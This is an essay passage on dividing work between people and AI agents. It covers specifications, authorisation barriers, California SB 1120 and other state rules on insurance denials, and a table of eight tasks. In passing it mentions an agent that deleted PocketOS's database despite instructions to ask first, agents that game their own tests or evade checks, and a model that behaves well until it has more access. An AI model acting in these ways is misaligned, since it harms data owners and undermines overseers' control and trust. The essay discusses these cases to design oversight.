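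Neither default seems right for every task. The delegator still has to decide who does the uncheckable part, using the same questions about accuracy, repetition and harm as for a whole task. If an error would do little damage, the agent can do that part. If an error could be disastrous and nobody knows whether the human or the agent is more accurate, it may be better to postpone the decision, or try it on a small scale, than to give it to either. Splitting is still useful, because the delegator has to answer those questions only about, say, the last paragraph of a letter instead of the whole letter.

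### Four forms of reservation

A person can keep control of a task in at least four ways, and they protect against different errors.

- *Doing the task.* The person produces the answer. This keeps out the agent's errors but not the person's own, and it takes the most time.
- *Judging first.* The person records an answer before seeing the agent's, and somebody looks into any disagreement. This keeps the two sets of errors more independent, but costs more than having either one work alone.
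- *Setting the specification and the tests.* The person decides what counts as success, and the agent does the work. This prevents the agent from lowering the standard, but the person can still write the wrong standard.
- *Authorising the act.* The agent may prepare everything, but only a person can delete the data, send the payment or release the product. This stops actions that nobody wanted, provided the person notices that something is wrong.

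The biologist uses the third form. She has the AI write the script, but she chooses which matches to count by setting a limit on the *e-value*, the number of equally good matches a search would be expected to find by chance. With a limit of 0.01, her 847 searches would produce about eight chance matches. With a limit of 0.00001, they would probably produce none, but she would miss more real, distant relatives.

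*Delegation* is only partly right to argue that she has to keep this choice because checking it takes the same expertise as making it. She or an agent could run the script on scrambled sequences to count the false matches, and on known relatives to count how many it misses. But no test can determine how many false matches she should accept for each real one, because that depends on what she wants to do with the results.

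The agent must also be unable to change the specification. In the system described in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), a person confirms the conditions for success before the agent starts, and the agent's own report can't count as evidence that it has met them. If a measurement fails, the system doesn't treat the missing result as a success. The paper tests this with agents that make mistakes, but not with agents that deliberately try to evade the check.

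Authorisation needs a technical barrier, because a written instruction to ask first didn't stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of the work should pass on only the permissions that part needs. But the barrier adds little except delay if the person approves everything without the time or information for a useful review.

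### When a person has to answer for the decision

People sometimes want a human to make a decision even if an agent would get it right more often. For example, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment may feel entitled to an explanation from someone who has looked at their case and can lose a licence for handling it badly.

California reserved this decision in 2024 with Senate Bill 1120. According to *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, an insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The notice to the treating physician must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional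 responsible for the decision.

Staff without a clinical licence may approve requests but may not deny them. The restriction deliberately applies only to denials, because a wrong denial can harm patients' health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The insurer also has a financial reason to deny.

Lawmakers could support reserving decisions for doctors without believing that doctors are more accurate than AI. *SB 1120* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on the bill, acknowledges that AI can make decisions with an accuracy that "vastly exceeds human capabilities", but raises concerns that training data often contain bias and that people often can't follow how an AI system reached its conclusion. Supporters also questioned AI's accuracy, and a statement on the California State Senate website warns that an algorithm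 doesn't fully understand a patient's history and can make erroneous or biased decisions.

Accountability doesn't require a person to make each decision. A hospital can be liable for scans that an agent reads, and an insurer could be liable for an agent's denials. A fine may change a company's behaviour more than a doctor's name on a letter, but it usually comes long after the patient needed treatment. The treating physician can ring the named professional that day and ask them to reconsider, so the telephone number provides a small external check, at least when the physician has time to call.

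Putting a person's name on a decision achieves very little by itself. Tomašev and colleagues warn against what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, where a person has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame. A doctor who signs a denial every few seconds would be in that position. The California law requires decisions within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but sets no minimum time for a review. KFF Health News cites press reports of insurers using algorithms to deny requests rapidly, apparently with little review by a doctor. Insurance executives have disputed or declined to discuss such uses of AI, and Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial".

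Other states have reserved different parts of the decision:

| State | What the law reserves |
|---|---|
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial even in part |
| California | A clinician must decide on a denial |
| Iowa | AI may do the first review, but a qualified reviewer must make the denial |
| Colorado | A clinician must review and approve a denial |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |

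This account of the Texas and Nebraska rules relies on a summary by the American Medical Association, Iowa's on the National Law Review, and Colorado's on the text published by the Colorado General Assembly. Colorado's wording seems to let a clinician start from a denial the AI has already prepared. This is probably weaker protection than having the clinician decide first, given how often wrong advice misled the doctors in the experiments on human approval. Nebraska's wording could allow even less human involvement, depending on what else counts as a basis for the decision.

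Many patients have none of these protections. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal law generally exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules, and that most workers with employer insurance are in such plans. The Trump administration has also proposed that Congress override many state AI laws.

### Eight tasks

The table applies the six questions to eight tasks. The last column is a judgement about current systems, and it could change with better checks or better evidence about accuracy.

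| Task | Would a check catch an error in time? | What matters most | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug with good tests | Usually | Whether the tests cover what users need | Agent fixes it, person controls the tests |
| Deleting stored data | Not without a delay or separate backup | Whether anyone can undo it | Agent proposes, person authorises permanent deletion |
| Choosing a statistical threshold | Partly | Which kind of mistake is worse | Agent calculates the effects, person chooses |
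| Marking scans normal | Rarely | Accuracy on scans with later diagnoses | AI and radiologist share the reading |
| Drafting a discharge summary | Partly | What the record leaves out | Agent drafts, clinician adds and signs |
| Denying insurance cover | Rarely, since few people appeal | Accountability | Clinician decides |
| Choosing a research metric | Rarely | Repetition of the error in later work | Agents test candidates, people choose |
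| Judging a model safe to release | Not reliably | Size of the harm, accountability | People judge first and authorise |

The *bug fix* is the easiest to delegate, but a person should control at least some of the tests. Otherwise the agent may write a test that matches its own misunderstanding.

*Deleting data* is a task to reserve because mistakes are permanent, even though it needs very little intelligence and an agent may well be more careful than a tired engineer. A 48-hour delay and a backup that the agent can't reach would remove most of that risk, and an agent could then handle routine deletions. A person would still have to authorise the final deletion when a customer has asked a company to erase everything, including backups.

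The *statistical threshold* should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Researchers can already fool themselves by trying several thresholds and keeping the one that gives the most interesting finding. An AI agent can do this faster, trying hundreds overnight, so it should record every threshold it tries.

The simple rule would reserve *marking scans normal* entirely for people. The Swedish screening trial is evidence against that, although it didn't test letting an agent clear patients alone. A health service that wanted to try that could start with the lowest-risk scans, have radiologists read a random sample of those the agent cleared, and count the cancers that appear later.

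For the *discharge summary*, the clinician can use a quick version of judging first by taking a minute, before opening the draft, to write down the three or four things the next doctor most needs to know. If the draft omits one of them, the clinician will notice, whereas someone who reads a fluent draft first may never think of it. The hospital could try this on a random half of its summaries to find out whether it catches enough omissions to justify the extra minute.

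A flaw in a *research metric* affects the work of every agent that works towards it, and the score still goes up. Agents can help by calculating how well each candidate metric would have predicted the results of finished projects. The team can also keep a second measure hidden, as Chen and colleagues did with one benchmark for each fault. If the main score rises and the hidden one doesn't, something is probably wrong with the metric. But both measures may miss the same thing, and people still have to decide what they are trying to achieve.

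*Judging a model safe to release* is the hardest of the eight. One wrong judgement affects everyone who uses the model, the harm may have no obvious limit, and nobody has good data on whether people or agents judge better. A developer can partly check the judgement by releasing the model to a small group first and withdrawing it if problems appear. That doesn't work if the developer publishes the weights, because other people will already have copies, and it may not work if the model behaves well until it has more access.

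People should therefore be the ones to authorise the release, and they should record their own judgement before reading an agent's assessment. The assessment is still useful because it may include a danger they missed, and a debate between AI systems might expose a weak argument. None of this ensures that people judge accurately. If they can't tell whether the model is safe, being able to delay the release matters more than having a human make the final decision.

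### Conflicts and costs

The criteria can conflict. An agent may make fewer errors than people but repeat the same one everywhere. Suppose 500 hospitals use one agent to write 500,000 discharge summaries a month, and it leaves out medicines that patients take only when needed. If this affects 1% of the summaries, it affects 5,000 patients a month. Doctors might make twice as many errors in total, but of many different kinds.

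Repetition also makes the agent's error easier to find and fix. If each hospital audits 20 random summaries and the hospitals pool their results, about 100 of the 10,000 audited summaries should have the same omission. The developer can then correct it for everyone at once, whereas unrelated human mistakes would each have a separate cause. Repetition is therefore a strong reason to reserve a task when the harm is irreversible and nobody checks the results, but a much weaker one when the harm is modest and auditors check often.

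Accountability can conflict with accuracy. If an agent judged medical necessity better than clinicians, California's rule would sometimes leave patients with the worse decision. One compromise is to let clinicians deny requests only when a separate AI assessment agrees. Suppose clinicians wrongly deny 5% of valid requests and the AI would wrongly deny 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 0.5% of valid requests. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be about 2.5%, half the clinicians' rate alone. A person would remain responsible for every denial, but the insurer would pay for more unnecessary treatments because the AI would block some correct denials.

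Reserving a task for people can lower accuracy and cause delays, even when it is the right choice. If people make errors in 6% of cases and an agent in 4%, keeping 10,000 cases for people means 200 more errors. If insurers reserved approvals as well as denials, a request that an agent could approve in a minute might wait days for a clinician.

The main drawback of reserving a task is often the expert time it takes. If a physician spent ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million denials that KFF counted for 2024, the reviews would take about 683,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 380 physicians. Reviewing all 52.8 million requests would take about 4,900 physicians. That time would otherwise be available for treating patients. Reserving only the denials takes much less of it, and most of the harm to patients comes from denials.

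If an institution doesn't provide the time for a reserved task, the work may go to an agent anyway, as in the model by Huang and colleagues. The task would still officially belong to a person, so nobody would think to audit it.

People also need practice to stay good at the tasks they keep. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that an agent would normally do, so that they can still judge the result. A patient or customer may then get a slightly worse answer so that someone can catch a worse error later. A hospital could reduce this risk by having staff practice on old cases with known outcomes, which would also show how accurate they are.
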